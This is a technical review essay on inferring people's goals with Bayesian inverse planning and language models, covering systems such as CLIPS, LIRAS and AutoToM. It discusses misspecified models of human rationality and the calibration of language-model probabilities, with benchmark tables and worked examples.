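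| Test | Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenAI o3 | LIRAS without inference | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Maze: ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Maze: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
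| Maze: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Maze: keys open other colours | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| Maze: human and assistant | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

A symbolic model helped Gemini little unless a planner and Bayes' rule did the rest of the inference. In the first four rows, Gemini did about as badly with the model as without it. LIRAS was also more consistent than o3, a much larger reasoning model, and did far better on the food trucks and the astronaut's packages. o3 scored higher in three rows, including the maze with a human and an assistant, which is the task closest to CLIPS, but those differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Since o3 dates from 2025, the comparison may be different with current models.

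One maze scene shows how a rule can change the inference. The player walks up a few squares and turns right. If each key works only once, people and LIRAS infer that she wants gem B, because someone after gem A would have gone left for the nearer keys. If keys are reusable, the key on the right opens both doors on the way to A, so people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely, while the other systems still infer B.

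However, LIRAS had considerable help. Its prompt contained a tutorial and a complete toy example, also set on a grid. The instructions listed every action the person could take, and the prompt told Gemini not to invent others. Gemini read the pictures square by square because it was unreliable on whole scenes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that reading square by square will not work for more complex images and that the approach does not extend to continuous spaces. They also acknowledge that the instructions had to state rules people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through buildings. LIRAS removes most of the coding, but someone still has to explain the world in words, and restaurants, for example, don't publish such explanations of their booking pages.

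### Filling in what nobody stated

People can reason about unfamiliar situations without being given rules, by drawing on what they already know. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to reproduce this. It answers questions about sports, such as how strong an athlete is or who will win the next match. The system has no planner, so it doesn't do inverse planning, but writing its model poses the same problem.

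The language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, first translates the observations and questions into code that refers to quantities it has not yet defined, such as an athlete's strength. It then writes out background knowledge in ordinary language, for instance that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which. Finally, it writes the full model as a program that assigns probabilities to the possible values. At the earlier stages Llama produces several candidates, scores them and keeps the best, but at the last stage the system accepts the first program that runs.

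The researchers tested this on invented tournaments of tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, in three experiments that gave progressively less guidance. The text explained how all the quantities were related in the first experiment and only named them in the second. In the third, 20 participants added remarks that would change their own predictions, for example that a player had just had an energy drink or had pulled a shoulder muscle, and 20 others judged the results.

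The first two experiments included hand-written models, but the third did not, because those models could not represent an energy drink. The generated models could, and one of them multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3 after the drink. Another multiplied it by 0.7 after the shoulder injury.

Overall, the generated models' answers matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. They were generally closer to people's answers than Llama's were when it answered directly or reasoned step by step. This advantage was largest in the third experiment, while the two approaches did about equally well in the biathlon. Wong and colleagues did not test stronger reasoning models, which they expect would both answer better on their own and write better world models.

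The researchers found several faults in the code. Sometimes the background text stated that a canoe's result depended on the rowers' average speed, but the program did not calculate an average. More seriously, the programs often got the order of events wrong, so that an injury did not affect later matches. Llama could handle the order of events once the researchers had given it a library of functions for "before", "during" and "after", but it struggled to invent such concepts. It also stayed close to the examples in its prompt, which for each sport included worked models of the other two. This is a problem for new domains, which are the most likely to need concepts that the examples lack.

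*AutoToM* (2025) addresses the earlier decision of what the model of the person should contain. Some questions can be answered from a person's goal and actions alone, but others also require a model of what she can see or what she believes. If she opens a cupboard and closes it again, the action may seem pointless under a model with only goals, but a model that includes beliefs can represent her as expecting to find something there. NIPE's designers made this choice in advance, and LIRAS makes it once, when it reads the instructions.

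AutoToM proposes variables and relevant moments in the story, performs Bayesian inverse planning with them, and uses the result to adjust the proposal, repeating this process to find a model that gives a confident answer to the question. This can correct a model that lacks an important variable, provided that the omission leaves the answer uncertain. If the first model gives a confident but wrong answer, AutoToM has no signal that the model needs to change.

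AutoToM also works only from text. Ying and colleagues wanted to compare it with LIRAS, so they had language models describe the maze animations, but the descriptions were too poor for a fair test. In one scene the player walked up and turned right, but GPT-4o wrote that she collected two blue keys.

### Errors that run

When a language model writes the world model instead of a designer, it can make mistakes, and how often it does so is largely unknown. Ying and colleagues mention invented details, syntax errors and the need for "multiple checks and resampling", but do not report how many models they discarded or how many faulty ones got through. The NIPE study reports discarding invalid code but not how much, and Wong and colleagues describe faults by example. The correlations suggest that most of the accepted models were adequate for their tests, but cannot show how many attempts each one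 took.

The checks also miss some kinds of fault. They establish only that the code is well formed and that the program runs to the end, and a model with a missing precondition can pass both. Suppose the language model leaves "(holding ?a ?k)" out of the unlock action, so that players can unlock doors without a key. A player at a fork wants gem A, which is behind a red door to the left. The only red key is to the right, and so is gem B, which is in the open. She takes three steps to the right to get the key.

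With the correct model, these steps are equally sensible for both gems, so each gem keeps a probability of 0.5. With the faulty model, someone who wants A should go straight to the door, so every step to the right adds 2 to the cost of reaching A. At β = 1, this makes each step 7.4 times as probable under B as under A. After three steps the odds are about 400 to 1, and the program gives B a probability of 0.998.

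Her walk back with the key would gradually restore the balance, but by then the assistant would have missed its chance to fetch the key for her.

A precondition that doesn't exist in reality is easier to notice than a missing one, because sooner or later the person will do something the model rules out, and the program can treat this as a sign that the model is wrong. If a precondition is missing, everything she does remains possible under the model. She only seems inefficient, which CLIPS normally attributes to a low β. A missing goal has a similar effect, and in LIRAS the same language model writes both the goals and the rules.

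People make mistakes of this kind too. The toy example in the LIRAS prompt lists three possible sets of costs for crossing black and white ground. In the first set, moving up, down or left on white ground costs 1, but moving right costs 4. Nothing in the example explains the difference, so it is probably a slip. A program with that cost would still run normally.

### Reading and repairing the model

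Defenders of written models can reply that anyone who reads the list of costs can find the mistake and correct it by changing one number. The unlock action is a few lines long, so someone who knows what to look for can see a missing precondition. Once it is corrected, every later inference uses the right rule. Nobody can find the equivalent line in a language model with billions of parameters.

Language models can explain their answers, but the explanation may not match how they reached them. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its ratings in the maze, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements even where the ratings resembled people's. In a PDDL model, a person reads the same text that the planner uses. Wong and colleagues found the problem with injuries by reading the programs, and fixed it.

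But inspection takes time and skill. LIRAS wrote a new model for each of the 235 scenes in its tests, and checking them all by hand would bring back much of the labour the language model was supposed to save. Someone who wants help organising her evening can't be expected to read PDDL, and if an assistant writes the model while she waits, nobody else has time to read it either. The case for inspection is therefore strongest for models that are used many times.

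The Web Agent Planning Language, which Zhi-Xuan proposes as the basis for a web assistant, is a compromise of this sort. It would be a reusable formal vocabulary for one broad domain. Zhi-Xuan argues that web agents built on language models are unreliable and unsafe because they lack coherent world models, and wants the assistant to plan over explicit descriptions of websites.

A shared vocabulary could include actions that recur across the web, such as logging in, filling in a form or paying. Specialists could write and check the definition of "pay" once, and a description of a new site would only have to state where payment happens and what must come first. Writing that description is a smaller task for a language model than writing everything from scratch, and is closer to what GPT-3.5 managed when it edited one action for NIPE.

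The vocabulary would still lack the restaurant's own rules. A person or program has to discover, for example, that this "Confirm" button charges a deposit on Fridays.

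## The assumption that people act and speak almost rationally

An accurate model of a booking page describes how the page responds to each click, but not why someone clicked. To infer that, a program also needs a model of the person. CLIPS assumes that the person takes efficient steps towards her goal, apart from occasional slips. It also assumes that she has a joint plan that gives the assistant a sensible share of the work, and that she mentions useful parts of that plan when she speaks.

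People can violate any one of these assumptions while satisfying the others. A player who has misread the map may walk in the wrong direction, even though she counts on the robot and asks it for the right key. Another may move efficiently but fetch every key herself because she doesn't know that the robot can carry them. A third may plan well with the robot in mind but say "red" when she means "blue".

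### One wrong step

In the earlier worked example, a human at a fork asks for a red key. Gems A and B are to the left and gem C is to the right, and only the plans for A and C involve a red key. Based on the request alone, C has a probability of 0.48. Suppose she wants C but absent-mindedly steps left, which adds 2 to the cost of reaching it. The probability of C then falls to 0.11 at β = 1 and to 0.0003 at β = 4.

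A lower β makes the program more forgiving, but the program then learns less from steps in the right direction:

| β | Probability of C after a step left | Probability of C after a step right | Steps right before C is 100 times as probable as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 19 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.9996 | 1 |

At β = 1/8, the lowest value CLIPS considers, a correct step raises the probability of C only from 0.48 to 0.54. In a small maze, she could reach the gem in fewer than 19 steps, and the assistant would have no chance to help.

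A single wrong step does little lasting harm if she notices it and turns back. Returning to the fork multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(2β), which exactly cancels the effect of the wrong step at any fixed β. The error matters if the assistant acts before she turns back, or if she never does.

### Slips and systematic mistakes

CLIPS spreads its prior over 33 values of β instead of fixing one. In a version with only two values, 1/8 and 4, that are equally probable at the start, one wrong step lowers the probability of C to 0.20, compared with 0.0003 at β = 4 alone. The probability stays higher because the step could have come from an erratic person who wants C.

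Now suppose she believes C is at the end of the left-hand corridor, and takes ten steps along it. Even with the wider prior, the probability of C falls to about 0.0002. An erratic person would probably have turned round at some point. Ten steps in a row look efficient, so the program infers that she is behaving rationally and wants A or B.

β therefore absorbs random slips but not errors that all point the same way. False beliefs produce such errors, and so do forgetting, habits and poor planning. Someone who has forgotten that she already used the blue key will keep walking towards the blue door. Someone who always orders from the same restaurant may open its website out of habit on the evening she meant to try another.

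Ying and colleagues noticed informally that their 2023 model's inferences were sensitive to a human standing idle for a few extra steps. Someone who needs the robot to open a door has a reason to wait, so the model may infer that a player who has only stopped to think wants a gem behind a door.

People are also more consistent in some situations than in others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits a model to people's choices between gambles, with separate β values for gains and losses. The fitted β was moderate for gains and close to zero for losses. CLIPS infers a single β for a whole episode, so for such a person its β would be too low for some decisions and too high for others.

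### The allowances in CLIPS

CLIPS allows for departures from each assumption. It uses a range of β values for inefficient movement, four sets of action costs for an uneven division of work in the maze, and a looser utterance model for household requests that leave all the fetching to the robot.

These allowances cover departures from rationality that the designers anticipated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used a different prior over β for the household domain than for the maze, to match the less efficient actions in the household problems. In a new domain, nobody would know in advance how efficiently people would act.

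CLIPS avoids the stronger assumption that the human and the assistant reason fully about each other's beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that assumption may require more strategic skill than people have. They cite *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, a 2020 paper in which Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan analyze how wrong models of people affect the learning of their objectives.

### The maze that CLIPS got wrong

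In the one maze where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, the human had moved inefficiently toward the gem she wanted. CLIPS then gave the wrong help with high confidence. It averages costs over the possible goals, weighted by their probability, so a gem with almost no probability has almost no influence on its choice.

CLIPS had stopped updating its estimate by then, as it did throughout the main experiments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that kept updating, and one that drew a single goal at random from the estimate and followed the plan for it:

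| How the assistant acted | Maze: precision / recall of help | Maze: relative plan length | Household: precision / recall of help | Household: relative plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost, fixed estimate | 0.97 / 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest average cost, updated estimate | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.12 |
| One goal drawn at random | 0.91 / 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 1.22 |

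Drawing a goal at random sometimes produced the right help in the maze that CLIPS got wrong, but it did worse overall. In the puzzle with two red doors, this method opened the riskier door 66% of the time, even though the other door led to both likely gems.

Updating the estimate worked much better. In the maze, CLIPS chose the right help every time. The version that used only actions improved even more, from a precision of 0.43 to 0.88. In one household problem, however, CLIPS and the simulated human kept reacting to each other without making progress.

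The success in the maze depended on the simulated human following a plan to her true goal whenever possible. If the robot assistant's behaviour became ten times as probable under random action as under a helpful plan, she went on alone. Her later steps were therefore reliable evidence of her goal. A real person who had misread the map might continue in the wrong direction, and each step would reinforce the robot's mistaken estimate of her goal. She might also follow the robot, assuming it knew something she didn't.

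### Who wrote the instructions

The 2023 study by Ying and colleagues was a weak test of the speech assumption. The researchers generated the movements with a planner, altered some by hand to make them more varied and ambiguous, and then wrote an instruction for each sequence themselves. People who know that a model is designed for requests about keys and doors will tend to write such requests.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based the CLIPS problems on communication they had observed between people in exploratory studies. They do not say whether the participants or the researchers worded the final instructions. Some of the instructions are realistically incomplete, but no untrained user in either study directed a working assistant in her own words, corrected herself mid-sentence, or repeated a request that the robot had misunderstood.

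Ying and colleagues acknowledge that real speakers may accidentally leave out important actions or describe a less efficient plan. They also describe a more thoughtful speaker than the one they model, who would consider which plans the listener might expect and mention the actions that distinguish her plan from those.

CLIPS also makes less allowance for confused speech than for confused movement. It updates its estimate of β from the human's movements but has no similar parameter for her words. In the worked example, a human who wanted B but misremembered the colour of its door would ask for the red key, and that request would count 10 to 1 against B. Even if she made more mistakes in her speech later, CLIPS would not give her words less weight.

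The close agreement between these models and human observers doesn't settle whether the assumptions are true. The 2023 model matched observers best at β = 1 when they had heard the instruction and at β = 0.5 when they had not. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that people expect others to behave with small to moderate noise. If observers overestimate how rational other people are, a model that also overestimates it can match them closely.

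### How much harm a wrong model of people does

Researchers have studied this question mostly in reward inference, which estimates how much a person values different outcomes instead of choosing one goal from a list. Reward inference usually assumes that people follow the same Boltzmann policy.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew each person's bias with one who always assumed a Boltzmann policy with β = 10. The wrong assumption made the inferred rewards far less accurate than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person can see a reward near the bottom of a grid but not the one at the top. She goes to the bottom, and the Boltzmann observer infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. But her choice is no evidence about the top reward, because she never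 considered it.

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly assess a cheaper package and buys a flashy one instead. A robot that doesn't know this will wrongly infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, by her true preferences, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot updates towards the opposite of what she wants. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure of someone's options could lean towards the safer kind.

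In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Their pessimistic result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, one can construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model as little as one likes in every situation, but whose values the model infers badly wrong from that record. The squared error is more than half of the largest error possible. This person has a peculiar tendency to take exactly the recorded actions. One illustration multiplies the weight of a narrow band around the recorded action by a billion for some of the person's possible values. Hong and colleagues consider such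 people unlikely to exist, because someone would have to tailor their biases to the data.

Their optimistic result gives an upper limit on the error:

average squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The constant c is larger when actions reveal more about the person's values. If this limit applies, halving the error in the model halves the largest possible average error in the result. The main condition is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes a person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

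The limit can also be very loose. For a person with false beliefs about how the world works, the corresponding limit on the KL divergence grows with 1/(1−γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the person values later rewards relative to immediate ones. This factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. For long tasks, the limit may therefore be too high to be useful, although the actual errors may be much smaller.

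Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled flying could easily mistake the crash site for the pad's location. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and blended it with a near-optimal one. The closer the blend was to the imitation policy, the more accurately the program inferred the pad's location.

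This is encouraging, but the test is favourable because it blends in more of the correct answer. A designer who adds one bias to a model doesn't know whether the change brings it closer to real behaviour.

The reassurance also covers only small errors in the model, and a player's false belief can cause a large one. In the maze example at β = 4, the program assigns almost no probability to a step left by someone who wants C, but a player who believes C is on the left will almost certainly take that step. The KL divergence at the fork is about 8, which means the program underestimates the probability of the step by a factor of roughly 3,000.

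### Language models also expect rational people

Language models learn from text by and about people, so they might be a good source of realistic expectations about human behavior. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. It compared five language models' predictions with people's actual choices, and compared both with the simple rule of choosing the gamble with the highest expected value, meaning its average payoff.

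People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with the real choices at 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed the rule less closely but did not predict people better. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to people's actual choices.

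In a second test, the models inferred preferences from choices. Someone who picks a sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who picks it over one. The models compared 47 such choices, and GPT-4o's ranking of how strongly each choice revealed a preference had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87. Liu and colleagues connect the two results through an earlier finding in psychology that people also interpret one another as more rational than they are. The language models had learned how people expect others to behave, which differs from how people actually behave.

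This shared expectation may help in interpreting speech. A speaker usually expects her listener to assume she is being sensible, and chooses her words accordingly. An assistant that makes this assumption will tend to understand her as a friend would. But when she takes a wrong turn, she isn't trying to communicate anything, so the expectation misleads the observer. A designer who replaces the planner with a language model may therefore keep the assumption of rationality without noticing.

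Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and studies of newer models measure something slightly different. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains in their own choices unless told otherwise. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models replaced the human participants in experiments on business decisions. The models reproduced the direction of many human biases, but their decisions were on average closer to optimal than the participants' were.

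*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) found a different mismatch in 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between a standard and a premium product after reading, for example, that the purchase was a treat or a routine replacement. On average, cues like the treat more than doubled the rate of premium choices, in line with how people respond. According to the theory tested in the paper, people respond this way because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. But in the ten models whose sensitivities to quality and price could be measured, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make the choices more human.

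None of these three studies tested whether models can infer a person's goal from mistaken behaviour, but they give reason to doubt that greater capability alone has given newer models an accurate picture of human decisions.

### Modelling the mistakes

SIPS already handles one kind of systematic error by modelling people as planners who look only a short way ahead. Ying and colleagues gave this up in 2023 when they switched to a Boltzmann policy. They acknowledge as a weakness that their model leaves out bounded rationality, the idea that people plan with limited time and effort. They cite a 2021 paper by Arwa Alanqary and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Tenenbaum, on modelling the mistakes of planners with these limits.

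A program can also include mistakes as hypotheses. For the player who believes that C is on the left, the list would contain "wants C and knows where it is" and "wants C but thinks it is on the left". Suppose 5% of people who want C have this false belief. If the ten steps to the left are about equally probable for them and for people who want A or B, the probability that the player wants C is about 0.04, instead of 0.0002 without the extra hypothesis. This is still low, but one clear remark or a single question could now make C the most probable goal.

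Allowing for mistaken beliefs requires more planning. If the player might also be wrong about whether each of five doors is locked, there are 32 possible sets of beliefs, and the 16 joint policies for the maze become 512. Sampling would reduce the number, as it does for goals, but the program would then need a proposal distribution likely to generate the player's actual mistake. The extra hypotheses also weaken the evidence from actions, because a walk to the left now fits more explanations.

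Someone also has to supply the 5%, though a program could learn such figures, and the mistakes themselves, from data. Hong and colleagues describe two earlier studies. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues learned people's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds to their actions, and so inferred their aims more accurately. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

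Liu and colleagues note that fairly simple machine-learning models successfully predicted people's choices between gambles after training on more than 13,000 problems. But the experimenters had set the payoffs, and at least 15 people had answered each problem. Records of everyday behaviour rarely include the person's real goal. A browser's history shows that someone left a booking page without reserving a table, but not whether she changed her mind or forgot what she came for.

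## When language-model probabilities mislead the inference

Even a program with a good model of how people act still has to interpret what they say, which requires the probability that a person with a given plan would say a given sentence. CLIPS instead uses a language model's probability that a string of words follows a prompt. The prompt contains a command and some example translations, but nothing about who is speaking or what she has already said. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) makes a similar substitution, using neural networks as a proxy for a "human language model" that nobody can observe directly.

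### Which errors cancel

Only the ratios between a sentence's scores under different plans affect the posterior, so an error in those scores matters only if it is larger under some plans than under others.

Sentence length is mostly not a problem for the inference. Long sentences are less probable than short ones, so comparing two different sentences requires a correction. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) compares a sentence's probability with the probability it would have if its words were drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For a sentence of N words and a vocabulary of size |Σ|, this adds N log |Σ| to the log-probability. CLIPS scores the same sentence under every plan, so this term cancels when plans are compared.

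However, other errors can accumulate more in a longer sentence. "Can you pass me the red key?" has seven words and a question mark. If the model overstates the evidence against a goal by a factor of 1.8 at each of these eight points, the total overstatement is a factor of 1.8^8, or about 110.

"Can you pass me the red key" is also the beginning of "Can you pass me the red key and the blue one?" If a program leaves out the question mark and the probability that the sentence stops there, its score covers both requests and unfairly favours plans that need two keys.

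Word frequency only partly cancels in the comparison between commands. Suppose a language model gives "glass" and "wineglass" each a probability of 0.5 when the command mentions that item. When the command doesn't mention it, the probability may depend mainly on how common the word is, for example 0.01 for "glass" and 0.0001 for "wineglass". "Glass" then favours the matching command by 50 to 1, and "wineglass" by 5,000 to 1. But a person who asks for the wrong item has usually made a slip, which may be just as likely with either word.

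Splitting probability among paraphrases causes another error. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example in which a model assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt is reworded without changing its information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The total for urgent action is 0.60 both times, but the probability of "urgent review" falls by more than half.

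CLIPS scores only the phrase the human used. "Can you get the red key?" fits both a handover command and a pickup command. Under the handover command, the language model might divide its probability among "pass", "hand", "give" and "get", while under the pickup command it might put most of it on "get". The human's choice of "get" is then evidence for the pickup command, but this evidence is misleading unless people divide their requests among these verbs the same way.

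The examples in the prompt can create such differences by accident. The CLIPS paper prints four of its 18 examples. The one about handing over a single key is an order, "Hand me the blue key", and the one about unlocking a single door is a question, "Can you unlock the door for me?" A model that picked up this pattern would treat "Can you" as evidence for unlocking. The full set may balance this out, but someone has to check for every new domain.

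### An inflated ratio

In the earlier worked example, the human's request for a red key favours gem A over gem B by 10 to 1. Suppose she wants B but has misremembered the colour of its door. After her step to the left, B still has a probability of 0.08. If the language model inflates the ratio to 1,000 to 1, and the ratio of C to B by the same factor, the probability of B falls to 0.0009.

Repetition makes this worse. A speaker might say "Can you pass me the red key?" and then, because the robot hasn't moved, "The red one, please." CLIPS assumes that the speaker draws a new command from the plan each time, so it multiplies the two likelihoods as if they were independent. If each sentence has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, the combined ratio is 100 to 1, although the second sentence adds almost no information.

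The last column of the table shows how many more steps she must take before B becomes more probable than A, assuming that β = 1 and each step adds 2 to the cost of reaching A.

| Evidence from her words | Ratio of A to B | Probability of B | Steps before B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, correct ratio | 10 to 1 | 0.081 | 2 |
| Two wordings, correct ratio for each | 100 to 1 | 0.0087 | 3 |
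| One request, inflated ratio | 1,000 to 1 | 0.0009 | 4 |
| Two wordings, inflated ratio for each | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0000009 | 7 |

The program can recover from even the worst of these errors if it keeps observing and the human moves efficiently. But when CLIPS chooses how to help, it excludes hypotheses with a weight below 0.02, so B influences the robot's choice only in the row where its weight is 0.08.

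The published experiments show little sign that language-model probabilities misled the inference, since the one maze that CLIPS got badly wrong involved inefficient movement. But these mazes are a favourable setting because the instructions name colours and actions that also appear in the commands. Each maze problem also has only one instruction, so repetition could not cause an error.

### Base models, tuned models and access

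Ying and colleagues used Curie in their 2023 study because they found it "reasonably calibrated" at scoring sentences and did not need a larger model's ability to write realistic ones. For CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used Curie in the maze and a newer base model, davinci-002, in the household. They cite research showing that tuning on instructions or human preferences can make a model overconfident and concentrate its probability on a few outputs.

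However, the researchers wanted more concentrated probabilities for the program that follows instructions literally. This program considers every command the robot could carry out, a much longer list than the commands in a single plan. In the maze, they used a tuned model, text-davinci-002, because it put more probability on the commands that seemed intuitively right. When OpenAI withdrew that model, they imitated the effect in the household by running davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how spread out a model's probabilities are, and halving it roughly squares the ratios between them, so a ratio of 10 to 1 becomes about 100 to 1.

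The same paper therefore uses flatter probabilities for one task and sharper ones for another. Both choices may have been sensible, but the right spread depends on how often people with each plan say each thing, which we can't infer from a model's general reputation for calibration.

Scoring a sentence this way also requires access to the model's probabilities. By 4 January 2024, OpenAI had shut down Curie and the rest of the original GPT-3 family, so nobody can reproduce the CLIPS results exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected davinci-002 to give similar results.

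*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) describes "truncated" records, in which a service returns only selected probabilities, such as those of the most likely alternatives. These can be enough when a model chooses from a few fixed answers. Dixon obtained nearly complete probabilities for three answer codes from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. But a human's sentence can contain a word whose probability the service does not return, and then researchers cannot multiply the word probabilities to get the probability of the whole sentence. They can avoid this by running a model with public weights, such as Llama 3.1, on their own computers, where they can read every probability.

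### How far off raw probabilities can be

Dixon tested whether language models' probabilities match the uncertainty that the evidence justifies. In his controlled experiment, a model read evidence about one of three possible states, and a known statistical rule determined the correct posterior. The task differs from scoring a sentence under a plan, but it tests the same assumption, that a model's probabilities for words can serve as probabilities for what the words stand for.

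The entropy of the raw probabilities had a correlation of about zero with the entropy of the correct posterior, so the models were no more uncertain when the evidence was unclear than when it was clear. After Dixon fitted a correction, the correlation rose to 0.74.

*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* includes one case from a similar study. The prior probabilities were 0.5 for a rising market, 0.3 for a falling one and 0.2 for a crisis. Given the evidence, the correct posterior put most of the probability on a rising market, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini both put almost all of it on a falling one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the correct posterior, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.521 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.569 for GPT-4o-mini. A fitted correction reduced these values to 0.022 and 0.031.

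The order of information in the prompt also mattered. Dixon compared the models' answers before and after he changed the prompt without changing the information in it. When he only reworded the prompt, the answers stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. When he moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, these figures fell to 71% and 81%. The comparison used only 24 scenarios, but it suggests that the order of information in a prompt like the one in CLIPS could affect the scores.

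Neither study compares a model before and after tuning, so neither shows that tuning caused the overconfidence.

### Flattening and refitting the scores

The simplest remedy is tempering, which raises the utterance likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1 before using it:

w ← w × P(action | plan) × P(utterance | plan)^λ

With λ = 1/3, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 becomes 10 to 1, and the probability of B in the worked example returns to 0.08. Tempering would also give CLIPS a parameter for a person's words that is a counterpart to β.

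But the same λ also weakens ratios that were already correct, turning 10 to 1 into about 2 to 1. If the human had wanted A and the model had scored her sentence correctly, tempering would lower the probability of A from 0.81 to 0.63. Tempering never changes which hypothesis the sentence favours, so in the market example no positive λ would make the sentence favour a rising market over a falling one.

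CLIPS could try to learn λ for each speaker, but probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to 1 over all possible sentences, and the total depends on λ. To compare different values of λ fairly, CLIPS would have to calculate that total for each command. Changing the temperature at each word is easier because CLIPS then only has to normalize over the vocabulary.

Dixon's correction is more flexible than tempering. For two states it would have this form:

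corrected log-odds = a + b × raw log-odds

The slope b scales the evidence up or down, as λ does, and the constant a removes a consistent bias towards one state. With three states, the correction also lets evidence about one pair of states affect another pair. Dixon fitted the correction on 240 scenarios and tested it on 100 new ones, where the average Jensen–Shannon error was about 0.04 for both models.

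Refitting the raw scores can't restore a distinction they have lost. If a language model gives "sort out the evening" the same score under a plan to book a table and a plan to cancel one, no correction can separate the two plans. Dixon shows that the error in the log-odds is at most 2δ/c, where δ is the noise in the raw scores and c measures how far apart the scores remain when the correct answers differ. With δ = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. With c = 0.05 it rises to 2, so correct odds of 1 to 1 could come out as 7 to 1.

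A correction must also be fitted to known correct answers. For CLIPS, these would come from people whose plans are known and who phrase their requests naturally. Such data would be most useful for rare mistakes, which also take the most people to measure. If 300 people whose plans have no use for a red key each make a request and none asks for one, the true rate of such requests could still be as high as 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people.

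A simpler safeguard is to limit how much one word can count against a goal, based on how often people misspeak. If about 1% of speakers name the wrong colour, a colour word should not count much more than 100 to 1 against any goal. A program could apply this limit by mixing a small share of the sentence's probability regardless of plan into its likelihood under each plan. Designers would still have to estimate how often people misspeak, and the rate may differ between an attentive participant in an experiment and someone cooking with children in the room.

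Dixon warns that a correction fitted for one model, prompt and set of states needs new validation when any of these changes. A web assistant would therefore need new data for each kind of task and each time a company replaced the language model.

### Asking the model for a judgment

A program can also ask a language model how likely something is, which works even when the service doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. Gelpí and colleagues do this for actions in LLM-augmented inverse planning (LAIP), the system that infers which of three restaurants someone prefers. At each step, LAIP uses separate prompts to ask the model for the likelihood of each possible action under each of the 20 hypotheses. It then normalizes these numbers and applies Bayes' rule.

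In one scenario, the person walks past the Chinese restaurant, sees that the Japanese one is closed, and turns back to eat at the Chinese one. The best explanation is that she likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP, using GPT-4o, gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked for the posterior directly, and 11.9% with step-by-step reasoning. Two other methods, which have a model reason and reflect repeatedly, gave it 3.7% and 0.3%.

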